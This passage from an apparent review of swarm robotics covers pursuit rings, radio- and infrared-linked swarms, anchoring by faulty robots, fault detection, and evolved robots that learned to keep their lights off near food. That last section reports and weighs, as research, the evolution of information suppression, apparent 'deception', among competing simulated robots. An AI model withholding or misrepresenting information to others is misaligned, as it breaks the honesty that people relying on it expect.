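Fang and colleagues designed their basic rule to form the ring. Each pursuer knows the positions of the target and of the next pursuer on either side. It calculates the gap between the directions it covers and those each neighbour covers, then moves round the target towards the larger gap while also closing in. A formula divides its speed between these two movements, favouring closing in when the pursuer is very near the target or very far from it, or when its two gaps are nearly equal.

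This rule is therefore meant to form a ring. It resembles the purpose-built controller in Vega and Nowzari's example of four identical circles. Fang and colleagues proved that moving round the target equalises the gaps between pursuers, assuming the target stands still. If there are enough pursuers for their speed, they block every escape route.

In simulation, three pursuers with 90% of the target's speed closed the ring after nine seconds and then caught the target. With 80%, each covered only 106 degrees, so at least 41 degrees always remained open. Fang and colleagues also ran the rule on four small ground robots, three of them chasing the fourth. A person steered the target so that the pursuers could not predict its movements, and they caught it with about 92% of its speed. However, the target slowed down whenever it turned, which gave the pursuers an advantage that the theory did not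 include. An external camera, rather than the robots' own sensors, located all the robots and passed on their positions.

*OA-ECBVC* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) builds encirclement into the rule in another way, for places full of obstacles. The method divides a rectangle centred on the target into cells, assigning each point to the nearest robot. Each pursuer trims its cell to keep clear of obstacles and other pursuers, then heads for the centre of what is left. When the cells are uneven in size, this moves pursuers towards open space, so they spread out around the target. Once they surround it, the rectangle shrinks and the pursuers close in.

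Wang and colleagues criticise rules that control the angles between pursuers, including that of Fang and colleagues, for depending too heavily on where the robots start and for ignoring obstacles. They argue that pursuers using their own method will settle into an even arrangement, but this assumes that the pursuers can outmanoeuvre the target, so it does not address faster targets. They tested the method in simulation and on mobile robots.

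The two methods also define "surrounded" differently. Wang and colleagues count a target as surrounded when it lies inside the shape with pursuers at its corners. Three pursuers evenly spaced around the target meet that test at any speed. But if the target is twice as fast as the pursuers, they cover only half of its possible directions, so half of its exits are open by Fang and colleagues' measure. A report that robots "encircled" a target is therefore weak evidence that the target could not have escaped.

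Robots with only local sensing have trapped targets without being given a formula for a ring. In one method, each robot detects other robots and targets within a limited range and exchanges no messages. It estimates how crowded its surroundings are, giving more weight to nearer robots, and uses that estimate to decide how to move relative to its neighbours and the targets. Robots also repel each other across their whole sensing range, which helps a large group split up among several targets. Depending on the situation, the robots form one ring, several rings or separate groups.

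The designers measured how evenly the robots surrounded a target by treating the direction from each robot to the target as an arrow of length one and averaging the arrows. The average has a length of zero if the robots surround the target evenly and close to one if they are all on the same side. Their tests, in simulation and on real robots, involved up to 40 robots and 8 targets.

These targets were easier to catch than the one in the group-chasing model. The robots had a higher top speed than the targets, which stood still until a robot came within range. The targets' escape reaction also weakened once a robot was very close, as though the robot were already attacking. The method shows that local sensing is enough to surround a slower target that reacts late, but not how the robots would do against a faster one.

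### Ring by design, ring by consequence

People wrote the rules in every case here, although Janosov and colleagues chose the strength and range of the repulsion by trying many values. Pursuers can also learn to chase in similar ways by reinforcement learning.

All the researchers wanted the pursuers to succeed, but only Fang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues specified a ring. The two wolf rules, the group-chasing rule and the rules for robots that respond to crowding contain no ring, so the encirclement they produce is unspecified, though still wanted. Muro and colleagues set out to reproduce how real packs hunt, and they included a rule that makes wolves spread out only when they are near the prey. The ring that follows is emergent but not accidental.

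A designer could have predicted the wolves' ring from the balance of forces, but the apparent ambush and the point at which a ring splits in two are much harder to predict without a simulation. Fang and colleagues proved in advance when their ring would close.

The wolf packs and the group chase were only simulated, so they provide no evidence about the reality gap. Physical robots did form rings, but Fang and colleagues relied on an external camera and a target that slowed down to turn. Their target was another small robot, so if a ring had failed, the target would only have escaped. If drones pursued people or vehicles this way in war, a ring that closed as intended could do far more harm than one that failed.

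## Robots that travel as a linked net, and the faulty ones that hold it back

The simulated wolves stayed together because they all followed the same prey. Robots with nothing to follow can stay together by keeping track of their links to one another. Two robots are linked if they are close enough to exchange radio messages or sense each other. In this section, a net is a group held together by such links, not a way of closing a target's exits.

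*Minimalist Coherent Swarming of Wireless Networked Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Nembrini, Winfield and Melhuish, 2002) introduced rules of this kind, and *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots* (Nembrini and Winfield, 2012) developed them into a family. Each robot has short-range infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles and a limited-range radio, which can detect a neighbour but not its direction.

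### Turning back when a link breaks

In the simplest version, two robots drive straight ahead in random directions. Every 100 time steps, each robot broadcasts a message and listens for the other's. If it hears nothing, it turns 180 degrees. Once it hears the other robot again, it picks a new random direction. The pair wanders as if joined by elastic. Both robots have to turn, because a single robot chasing another at the same speed might never catch up.

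If every robot in a larger group turns back whenever it loses a link, the group clumps together, because the turning stops only when all the robots are within range of one another. Nembrini and Winfield's first remedy, the α-algorithm, makes a robot turn back only if its number of links falls below a threshold, α. In simulation, 85% of runs with 20 robots kept the net together, but only 66% of runs with 60 robots did. A run failed if any break in the net lasted longer than 1,000 time steps.

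Counting links fails when a single link joins two parts of the net. Suppose robots A, B and C are all linked to one another, D is linked to E, and only the link between C and D joins the two groups. If α is 1 and C and D lose contact, C still has two links and D still has one. Neither is below the threshold, so no robot turns back and the net splits. With a higher threshold, the same problem arises with larger clusters. If α is 6, two tight clusters of seven robots can drift apart. This can happen in more places in a larger swarm.

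### Counting shared neighbours

In the β-algorithm, robots also broadcast lists of their neighbours, so each robot can tell whom its neighbours are in contact with. Every 100 time steps a robot follows this rule:

1. For each neighbour lost since the last check, count how many of the remaining neighbours still have a link to the lost robot.
2. If that count is β or less for any lost robot, turn through 180 degrees.
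3. Otherwise, if the number of neighbours has risen, turn in a random direction.
4. Otherwise, drive straight on.

Obstacle avoidance takes priority over these rules. In the example above, C finds that neither A nor B has a link to D, and D finds that E has no link to C. Both counts are zero, so C and D turn back whatever the value of β.

The rule also acts before the net depends on a single link. Suppose the same five robots start closer together, with eight links: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, B–E, C–D and D–E. If β is 1, the A–B link breaks first and the D–E link breaks later.

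| Broken link | Robot | Remaining neighbours | Neighbours still linked to the lost robot | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A | C, D | C, D | Drive on |
| A–B | B | C, D, E | C, D | Drive on |
| D–E | D | A, B, C | B | Turn back |
| D–E | E | B | B | Turn back |

A and B can safely part because C and D still connect them. When D and E part, only B connects E to the rest, so D and E turn back while E still has that link. When they regain contact, each gains a neighbour and so picks a random direction. If β had been 2, A and B would have turned back as well. Higher values of β make the net tighter.

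In simulation, a β of 2 was enough to hold the net together, and the net's connectivity no longer fell as the swarm grew. β also controls how much ground the swarm covers. When Nembrini and Winfield raised β from 1 to 20 in a swarm of 40, the robots drew together over about 100,000 time steps. When they lowered it again, the swarm spread out in about a quarter of that time. This method requires longer messages than the α-algorithm and, unlike it, a unique identity for every robot.

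Real robots did much worse than simulated ones. Nembrini and Winfield ran the β-algorithm on up to seven wheeled robots in an arena 9 metres wide. The radios had a range of hundreds of metres, so the team measured the distances between robots with infrared and let them exchange messages only within about 1.2 metres. Robots typically left the net after about two minutes, or 35 rounds of messages, compared with 1,000 rounds in a simulated run. Nembrini and Winfield mostly blame the obstacle sensors, which all worked on the same frequency and so interfered with one another, making robots swerve to avoid things that weren't there. They accept that the trials did not prove that the rule can hold a real group together. Changing β tightened or loosened the real groups, though less than in simulation.

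### How the net reaches a light

Nembrini and Winfield then gave their simulated robots a light sensor that detects only whether a robot is lit by a distant lamp or shaded by another robot. No robot can tell which way the lamp lies, and the rule contains no instruction to steer towards it. The only change to the rule is that a robot turns back after every lost link if either it or the robot it has lost is lit, which amounts to an infinite β for lit robots.

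Lit robots therefore bunch together on the side of the swarm facing the lamp and barely move. Shaded robots hold their links more loosely and wander, but they turn back whenever they lose contact with a lit robot, so they collect around the bunch. Some of them end up on its bright side, where they become lit and shade others. The newly shaded robots start to wander, and a new bunch forms slightly nearer the lamp. As this repeats, the whole swarm moves towards the light.

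The swarm moves very slowly. In a million time steps, the best swarm travelled about 400 units of distance, a twenty-fifth of the 10,000 that a lone robot could cover driving straight. Swarms of about 20 robots with a β of 2 did best. A swarm needs a mixture of lit and shaded robots to move, but almost all the robots in a small swarm are lit, and few in a large one are. Raising β for the shaded robots makes them behave more like the lit ones, which slows the swarm. With β at 1, almost every run ended with a broken net.

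Noise also weakens the difference in behaviour between lit and shaded robots. When Nembrini and Winfield added 10% noise to every sensor, motor and message, some swarms moved away from the lamp. Lost messages were the main cause, because a robot that misses a message treats the link as broken and turns back even in shadow. Errors in the light sensor made little difference.

### Obstacles and layers

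Nembrini and Winfield also placed three obstacles between the swarm and the lamp. Swarms of 10 and 20 robots with a β of 2 squeezed through the gaps. A swarm in an obstacle's shadow spread out at random until a robot at its edge caught the light, and then the whole swarm moved in that direction. No robot had a rule for how a group should get round an obstacle. But at a β of 3, most swarms held together too tightly to fit through the gaps, and a swarm of 60 with a β of 2 broke apart because the robots that had passed through pulled harder than the links behind them could hold.

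When a swarm reached the lamp, the robots surrounded it, much as the pursuers in the previous section surround a target. Nembrini and Winfield compare this to an amoeba swallowing food.

Layers formed when groups of robots had different fixed values of β and there was no lamp. Robots with a value of 7 gathered in the middle, those with 3 settled around them, and those with 1 ended up on the outside. A robot with a high β turns back after most losses, so it stays where it is, while one with a low β drifts until it reaches the edge. The process took hundreds of thousands of time steps because the robots had to find their places by wandering without breaking the net.

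The team also sorted three groups into a line of bands by making robots react more strongly to losing members of particular groups. Two groups were given a preference for the third, which ended up between them. Here the designers came closer to specifying the pattern, because the order of the bands follows directly from those preferences. All the results with a lamp, obstacles or layers come from simulation.

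### An infrared version with ten real robots

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, got a related swarm to travel to a beacon on real robots. They used ten e-pucks and no radio. Each robot flashes infrared light 80 times a second, and a ring of eight sensors detects the flashes of its neighbours. The rule, called the ω-algorithm, has two parts:

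1. If another robot or an obstacle is too close, turn away from it.
2. If more than 2.5 seconds (the threshold ω) have passed since the last such turn, turn towards the estimated centre of the nearby robots.

A robot that hasn't had to avoid anything for a while is probably drifting away from the group. Each robot therefore uses a timer to detect drift, instead of the lost radio messages used before, and doesn't count links or keep lists.

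To make the swarm move, Bjerknes and Winfield gave lit robots a slightly larger avoidance distance than shaded ones. Lit robots are at the front, with most of their neighbours behind them, so avoiding those neighbours sooner tends to move them towards the beacon. The timer then makes the others follow. This works only with at least five robots, and a swarm of ten averaged 12.4 centimetres a minute.

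### Why a robot with dead motors is worse than a dead robot

Engineers often assume that swarms tolerate faults because no single robot is essential. Bjerknes and Winfield tested that assumption by considering three kinds of failure:

- A robot fails completely, for example because it loses power.
- Its infrared sensors fail, so it may wander off and become a moving obstacle.
- Its motors fail, but it goes on sensing and flashing.

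A completely dead robot gives out no flashes, so the others treat it as an obstacle, steer round it and move on. A robot that has lost only its motors keeps flashing, so its neighbours include it in their estimates of the centre and may turn back towards it whenever their timers run out. The rule that keeps stragglers from getting lost also pulls healthy robots back to one that cannot move, an effect Bjerknes and Winfield call anchoring. The rest of the swarm escapes only if its movement towards the beacon overcomes the pull. Winfield and Nembrini, in *Safety in Numbers* (2006), had already found the same weakness in the radio-linked swarm.

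Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the ten robots took to leave the failed ones behind, which they call the self-repair time. They ran ten trials of each kind. For comparison, they worked out how long a swarm would take to pass a failed robot that didn't slow it down.

| Failure | Average self-repair time |
|---|---|
| Failed robot that causes no delay (calculated) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
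| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, less than the normal variation between runs. One robot with dead motors delayed it by about nine minutes. The last figure in the table overstates the swarm's performance, because with two such robots the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten trials. Even in those six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. In one trial with a single motor failure, a healthy robot kept circling the failed one after the others had gone.

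### When more robots make the swarm less reliable

Adding robots should help if the swarm needs only a fixed number of them. Let *M* be the average time before a robot fails. The chance that a robot still works after time *t* is then *p* = e^(−*t*/*M*), and the chance that at least *k* of *N* robots still work is

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *N*,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. Bjerknes and Winfield took *M* to be 8 hours, from a study that tracked 13 robots for two years. If five working robots are enough, a swarm of 10 has a 29% chance of still having five after 8 hours. A swarm of 20 has a 91% chance.

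This calculation leaves out anchoring, so Bjerknes and Winfield made two changes. They required 90% of the robots to keep working, because the swarm of ten always escaped from one robot with dead motors but often failed to escape from two. They also set *t* to the self-repair time. A larger swarm has farther to travel before its last robot is clear, because its width grows as √*N*. Its speed also falls as 1/√*N*, so the self-repair time is proportional to *N*. It is 879 seconds for ten robots, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

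For ten robots, *t* is 879 seconds and *M* is 28,800 seconds, so *p* is e^(−0.0305), or 0.970. At least nine robots must still be working. The chance that all ten are working is 0.970¹⁰, about 0.737, and the chance that exactly one has failed is 10 × 0.970⁹ × 0.030, about 0.228. The reliability is the sum of the two, about 0.97.

For 40 robots, *t* is 3,516 seconds, almost an hour, and *p* falls to 0.885. The swarm can lose four robots and still escape, but it will lose 4.6 on average, and the formula gives a reliability of about 0.51, compared with 0.89 for 20 robots. Reliability falls steeply because each additional robot lengthens the escape, which gives every other robot more time to fail. At about 35 robots, the chance that a given robot fails during the escape reaches 10%, the largest share of its robots that the swarm can lose. Tripling *M* to 24 hours keeps the reliability near 0.9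 for swarms of up to 70 robots.

The exact figures deserve little weight. All the trials used ten robots, so nobody has tested whether a swarm of 40 really needs 90% of its members. Times also varied widely around the 879-second average, with a standard deviation of 417 seconds. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that every failure is a motor failure that leaves the robot flashing. If failed robots were instead completely dead, an escape took 38.7 seconds per robot, and the swarm could tolerate losing a fifth of its members, as the ten-robot swarms did in the trials, the formula would give a 40-robot swarm a reliability above 0.99. Reliability here therefore depends more on what failed robots can still do than on how many fail.

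Bjerknes and Winfield argue that even if their model applies only to this swarm, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that swarms are automatically robust and scalable. They are right, but this doesn't mean that all swarms are fragile. The puck-pushing robots, for example, treated a stopped robot as an obstacle and did not wait for it. Anchoring threatens swarms whose rule makes robots stay near their neighbours, which includes most flocks.

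### Isolating and recharging failed robots

Winfield and Nembrini suggested in 2006 that robots should recognise partly failed neighbours and isolate them, as an immune system isolates infected cells. Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016), in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, developed that idea for robots whose batteries are too low to drive the wheels but can still power the signals. The fault is realistic, since four real e-pucks kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels stopped.

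Timmis and colleagues first reproduced the problem with ten simulated robots. The swarm left one or two failed robots behind and reached the beacon, but when three failed, it stopped around them and never arrived. The researchers then tried two simple remedies, in which a failed robot receives energy from either the nearest healthy robot or up to three healthy robots. Both worked with one or two failures. With three or more, the swarm still fell short of the beacon, partly because the donors ran low on energy.

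Timmis and colleagues' final method copies the granuloma, a cluster of immune cells that forms round an infection and contains it. Healthy robots surround the failed ones, which limits their effect on the rest of the swarm, and recharge them. They report that this lets a simulated swarm carry on towards the beacon. The method uses the robots' tendency to gather round a failed robot as part of the repair, but it helps only if the fault is a flat battery, since recharging would not fix a broken motor.

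### Finding the faulty robot

Other researchers have focused on detecting failures, but the kind that causes anchoring is difficult to detect. One common method has robots send regular "heartbeat" signals and treats silence as a fault. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) point out in *Bugs with Features* that a robot that has stopped moving may keep broadcasting, in which case this method misses the fault.

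Shefi and colleagues' own method relies on cameras. A moving robot sees its neighbours shift partly because it is moving itself, so it cannot easily tell whether one of them has stopped. Each robot therefore pauses from time to time, as locusts do. While it is still, any movement it sees is its neighbours' own, and it marks those that are too slow as faulty. When it sets off again, it avoids them instead of following them. A healthy robot may look faulty while it pauses, so the pauses have to be short, and robots react to suspects partly at random to limit the harm from mistakes. In simulations, the healthy robots kept moving in a common direction despite severe faults.

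Two other approaches deal with faults other than permanent breakdowns. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes predicting and fixing gradual wear before it hinders the swarm, and reports that this did at least as well as reacting to failures in almost all the cases tested. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) covers faults that come and go. A robot compares the data it receives with data that arrives through backup paths, and concludes there is a fault if enough comparisons indicate one.

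In September 2026, the French website Techno-Science reported that a robot swarm could now find its abnormal members without a central computer (Adrien, *Cet essaim de robots sait faire le ménage dans ses propres rangs*, 2026). The research, from the University of Utah, is described in *SyncSBC* (Raveendra, Mattson and Brown, 2026). It used HeRo+ robots, the cheap machines on which Mattson and colleagues had earlier tested their discovered behaviours.

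Each robot has one distance sensor, and a neural network on the robot uses its recent readings to judge whether the whole group is gathering, dispersing or driving round in a ring. Raveendra and colleagues trained the network on eight simulated robots, and it was right more than 95% of the time on simulated data it had not seen in training. Neighbouring robots exchange their judgements until they agree. If a robot keeps rejecting the behaviour the others have agreed on, it raises its estimate of the likelihood that it is abnormal.

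Raveendra and colleagues tested this with eight real robots. In one scenario they stopped a robot while the others were dispersing, and in another gave two robots a different rule from the rest. The altered robots' estimates rose in both scenarios. These are two demonstrations, and the researchers don't report how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm. The robots identified the abnormal members but did not isolate or repair them, which the researchers mention only as possible uses.

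The method suits a robot with dead motors, because its sensor, computer and radio still work and it can diagnose itself. A robot with a faulty sensor would have to diagnose itself from bad data. The network can also recognise only three behaviours, so if the whole swarm fell into some other pattern, the robots might all agree on one of the three and none would stand out.

### A wanted net and an unwanted anchor

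People wrote all the rules for moving and holding the net together. Only the Utah robots' ability to recognise group behaviour came from training. Nembrini and Winfield wanted a connected swarm, and changed the rule for lit robots to make it move. Its ability to get round obstacles and surround the lamp was an unplanned benefit. Nobody wanted faulty robots to anchor the swarm, but this results from the same attraction that holds it together.

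All of this was hard to foresee from the rules. In *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots* (2008), Winfield, Liu and colleagues call it "very difficult" to model a swarm's overall behaviour from that of its robots. Anchoring was easier to anticipate, because Winfield and Nembrini considered how each way a robot could fail would affect the others, but predicting how long it would last still took trials.

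On real robots, the radio-linked net usually broke up within minutes, while the infrared swarm travelled to its beacon as intended. The only harm occurred in the laboratory, where faulty robots delayed the swarm, stranded healthy robots and sometimes stopped the whole group.

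## Robots that evolved to hide where the food is

Every robot in a linked net runs the same rule, so none gains by withholding information. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues in Lausanne, Switzerland, gave simulated robots a light that other robots could see and let artificial evolution determine when they switched it on. Under most conditions, the robots evolved to mark food or poison with the light, which raised their groups' scores. When robots in the same group competed with each other, a robot could gain by withholding information, and they mostly kept their lights off near food.

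### Food, poison and a blue light

The arena was a square with 3-metre sides. Food and poison stood near opposite corners, and both gave out the same red light, which robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one, which was grey for food and black for poison. In each one-minute trial, ten robots started from random positions. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot on the grey paper gained a point and a robot on the black paper lost one. Only eight robots could fit round the food, and they sometimes pushed each other off it. Robots lost no points for lighting up, but doing so could attract competitors.

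Each robot had two tracks for driving, a camera that saw in all directions and a ring that could glow blue. Its controller was a small neural network. Eight inputs recorded the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the camera's view. Two more registered food and poison. Each jumped to 1 when the robot touched the matching paper, then shrank by 5% every 50 milliseconds. Later experiments added an input with a constant value. The robot multiplied each input by a weight between −1 and 1 and added up the results, once for each track and once for the light. The light came on if its sum was above zero.

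A single weight can therefore make a robot turn off its light at the food. Suppose the other inputs add 0.5 to the sum that controls the light, and the weight on the food input is −0.8. Away from the food, the sum is 0.5 and the robot glows. On the grey paper, the sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and the light goes out. The light comes back on half a second after the robot leaves, when the food input has shrunk far enough.

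The weights started random. In every generation, 1,000 robots in 100 groups had ten trials each. A program then selected 200 of them and bred the next generation from their weights, mixing pairs and adding random changes. Floreano and colleagues ran 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times under each condition. A single run would have taken almost a year of nonstop trials in one real arena, so they used a simulator that modelled the robots' physics.

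### Whose score counts

Floreano and colleagues kept the points the same in every condition but varied who shared a group and how the program selected the 200 robots. Each group contained either ten robots with identical weights or ten with different weights. The program selected either the 200 robots with the highest individual scores or every robot from the 20 best groups.

| Robots in a group | Selection picks | Where robots lit up | Effect of lights on average score |
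|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best groups | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Identical | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Different | Best groups | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Different | Best individuals | Mostly away from food | Lower |

The last column compares these robots with others whose lights the team had disabled. In her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) reports a loss of 4.7% in the bottom row and gains of 7.1% to 16.7% in the other rows.

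An invented example shows why the selection method matters so much. Suppose a robot at the food lights up, and seven others arrive ten seconds earlier than they would have done. At 20 points a second, they gain 1,400 points between them. The crowding pushes the lit robot off the food for five seconds, so it loses 100 points. If the robots have different weights and the program ranks individuals, the lit robot's weights are less likely to be selected, because its score fell while its competitors' scores rose. If all ten robots are copies, their shared weights gain 1,300 points overall. If the program ranks groups, the whole group's chances improve, including the lit robot's.

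With identical robots and selection of whole groups, two honest codes evolved. Robots in 12 of the 20 populations lit up mainly near food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight they lit up mainly near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Populations with the food code scored about a third higher, but no population under this condition switched to it in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have broken a code that already worked.

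### A clue that no robot evolved to give

The competing robots lit up mostly away from the food, yet in 17 of 20 populations they still tended to drive towards blue light. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) went back to this condition in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* to find out why.

Their answer also helps with a more general problem. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020) points out that a signal and a suitable response have to evolve together, because either one alone may be useless or harmful, and selection can easily remove it. In the 2009 study, the robots could respond to crowding before any signal had evolved.

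Mitri and colleagues first forced the robots to emit blue light at random, half the time. As the robots got better at finding food, more of them stood beside it, so more blue light came from there. Biologists call information that an animal gives off inadvertently a cue, as distinct from a signal, which has evolved because of its effect on others. After nine generations the robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

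To measure how much the light revealed, the team ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by their amount of blue light, and counted how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are these shares, the information index is

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*)/ln 4, with *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if its position is certain. For example, the index would be 0.12 if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

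In the second experiment, the use of the light could evolve:

- In the first three generations, the robots lit up about half the time everywhere.
- By generation 16, the index had risen to its peak of 0.12, because robots were gathering at the food with their lights still flashing.
- Between generations 16 and 46, the index fell steeply. Robots that lit up at the food drew a crowd, so those that stayed dark there tended to score better and pass on their weights.
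- After generation 52, the robots were significantly less likely to light up near food than near poison.
- In the last ten generations, they lit up for only about 12% of the time they spent at the food.

### Why the food never went completely dark

Mitri and colleagues attribute the remaining light to a feedback loop. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it closely, and lighting up at the food puts a robot at a disadvantage. As robots go dark, the light becomes a poorer guide and others follow it less. The disadvantage then shrinks, so selection against lighting up weakens and random changes to the weights keep bringing it back.

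The measurements weakly support this. The team put each robot near a stationary, lit robot and recorded whether it approached or retreated, on a scale from −1 (always retreats) to 1 (always approaches). Attraction averaged 0.2 when lights flashed at random, but only 0.06 when their use could evolve. Selection against emitting light was stronger when attraction was greater, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

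In another test, from generation 250 onwards, the team cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its earlier value. Robots at the food went from lighting up 12% of the time to 8%, but the light remained just as informative. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food and stayed there, which made up for each one lighting up less often.

Crowding also explains why robots did not evolve to avoid blue light. If eight robots are at the food, each lit 12% of the time, and two are roaming the arena, each lit half the time, then on average about one lit robot is at the food and one is somewhere in the other 98% of the arena. Blue light is still more likely to come from the food than from any other spot of the same size.

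Because selection was weak, the robots' behaviour varied widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third were repelled by blue light.

### Degrees of relatedness

Real groups often fall between ten copies and ten strangers. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tried five levels of relatedness, which they defined as the chance that a robot seeing a light is a copy of the robot that made it. For example, relatedness is 0.54 in a group of eight with six copies and two others. They selected the best individuals and ran 30 populations at each level.

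The more related the robots were, the more reliably blue light pointed to food and the higher the robots scored, although scores levelled off at a relatedness of 0.75. Among robots that could not see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to the score, so the gain came from the signals. Related robots lit up more at the food and less elsewhere, but no more often overall.

In later simulations, reported in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) evolved 20 populations of cooperating robots and again found two communication strategies. The strategy a population evolved depended on the order in which new traits happened to appear. The more complex strategy was less efficient, but the populations that used it won when the team made all 20 populations compete.

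Communication can also evolve without group selection or a scoring formula. In *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (2016), simulated robots had no score and reproduced when two of them came close to each other. Communication still evolved, presumably because both partners gain from meeting.

*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) states that a swarm does better at the task its user sets when each robot's own interest more closely matches the group's welfare. The paper applies this general principle to swarms whose robots learn from one another while they work, where interests could diverge after deployment.

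### Is "deception" the right word?

The 2007 paper called the competing robots' strategy "deceptive", and the press took up the idea, as in Yong's (2009) article *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. By then the researchers had moved away from the word. The 2009 paper uses the term "information suppression", and Mitri's thesis concludes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other".

There is a case for calling this deception. Robots lit up more near poison than near food, and others were still drawn to blue light, so a light could lead them to the poison. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, compares lighting up at poison with dishonest signals in nature.

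Deception in the ordinary sense takes intent, and these robots have none. Their controllers consist of about thirty weights, with no record of what another robot knows or expects. Language Log's *AI deception?* raises a similar objection to reports that chatbots lie "on purpose". But biologists also call the false alarm calls of great tits deceptive, because the calls scare other birds away from a crowded food source, whatever the caller has in mind.

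Mitri's test, which does not involve intent, counts a signal as deceptive if receivers do worse than they would without perceiving it, and as merely unreliable if they do worse than they would with a random signal. The 2009 results favour "unreliable", because blue light still pointed weakly towards food, and selection would probably have removed the robots' attraction to the light if following it had usually been harmful.

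The 2010 results make it less clear whether the robots deceived each other. Unrelated robots that could see blue light scored lower than those that could not, which looks like deception by Mitri's own test. But the two kinds of robot evolved separately, so they may have differed in other ways. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots that reacted most extremely to blue light and scored almost nothing. Those robots may have done poorly because their own weights were badly set, rather than because other robots' lights misled them. However, they would lower the average by only about 2%, less than half of the 4.7% loss.

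A more direct test would be to disconnect the blue-light inputs of already evolved robots and see whether their scores rose. Until someone does that, "hiding" describes the measurements better than "deceiving".

### The same points, two strategies

Selection set the robots' weights, and nobody programmed them to signal food honestly or to leave it unlit. The researchers were studying how communication evolves, so they had no reason to prefer either outcome. A designer who wanted the robots to find food quickly would have wanted honest lights, but could have failed to get them with the same scoring by ranking unrelated robots individually.

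Before letting the lights evolve, Mitri and colleagues reasoned that competing robots should conceal the food, but they were surprised that some light remained. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, some robots lit up after finding the food, then drove behind it, where it blocked the other robots' view. That story comes from a personal communication, not from the published papers.

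Floreano and colleagues transferred evolved controllers to real robots and report that the robots behaved as they had in simulation. They support this with a video but don't say how many trials they ran. The 2009 study evolved its robots entirely in simulation, where the only harm was a lower score, although Yong's article reads as if physical machines had competed for hundreds of generations.

In most of the swarms in the earlier sections, every robot runs the same rule, as in the groups of identical robots here. Hiding is a greater risk when each robot adapts separately and keeps any change that improves its own score.

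## Predators and prey that learn to chase and flock

The robots that hid the food competed against others with the same goal, but predators and prey have opposite goals. Whenever one side improves, the other faces a harder problem. Researchers have used this contest to produce complicated group behaviour with very simple scoring, first through artificial evolution and later through reinforcement learning.

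In an early study, *Emergence of Cooperation in a Pursuit-Evasion Game*, Nitschke (2003) compared three ways of evolving teams of simulated robots to capture one or two prey. The most successful, called multiple pools, gave team members different genotypes, the coded settings that evolution varies. The robots took on specialised roles, and the method worked with every team size tested. It also outperformed a hand-written cooperative pursuit rule. Differences between robots had led to hidden food when selection favoured the best individuals, but here they were an advantage.

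### One point for a catch

Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator–prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, tested whether prey would flock without a reward term for flocking. Earlier researchers had often rewarded something close to flocking, for example by penalising an agent that lost its neighbours. Li, Li and Zhao gave a predator a reward of +1 while it touched a prey, and gave that prey −1. Caught prey stayed in the arena, so a longer contact brought them a larger total penalty. Every agent also received a small penalty for moving, equal to 0.01 times its forward push plus 0.1 times its turning rate.

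Ten times a second, each agent sets how hard it pushes forward and how fast it turns. It bases both on its own position, velocity and heading, and on the relative positions and headings of up to six of the nearest predators and six of the nearest prey. One neural network, called an actor, controls all the prey, and another controls all the predators. Each actor learns using a critic, a separate network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Training adjusts the critic to fit the rewards agents received, and adjusts the actor towards actions for which the critic estimates a high reward.

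Li, Li and Zhao trained three predators and ten prey together for 2,000 ten-second episodes in a square arena with 2-metre sides. An agent that left on one side reappeared on the opposite side, which imitates open space.

They measured flocking in two ways. Spacing is the average distance from a prey to its nearest neighbour, as a share of the greatest possible distance. Alignment is cos(*φ*/2), where *φ* is the angle between the headings of nearest neighbours. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they point opposite ways. Random headings give an average alignment of 2/π, or about 0.64.

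During training, alignment rose from 0.65 to about 0.82, and spacing fell from 22% to about 19%. These figures are averages over whole episodes, which begin with the prey scattered at random. Once flocks had formed, alignment reached about 0.96, equivalent to headings 33 degrees apart, and spacing fell to about 15%, or 21 centimetres.

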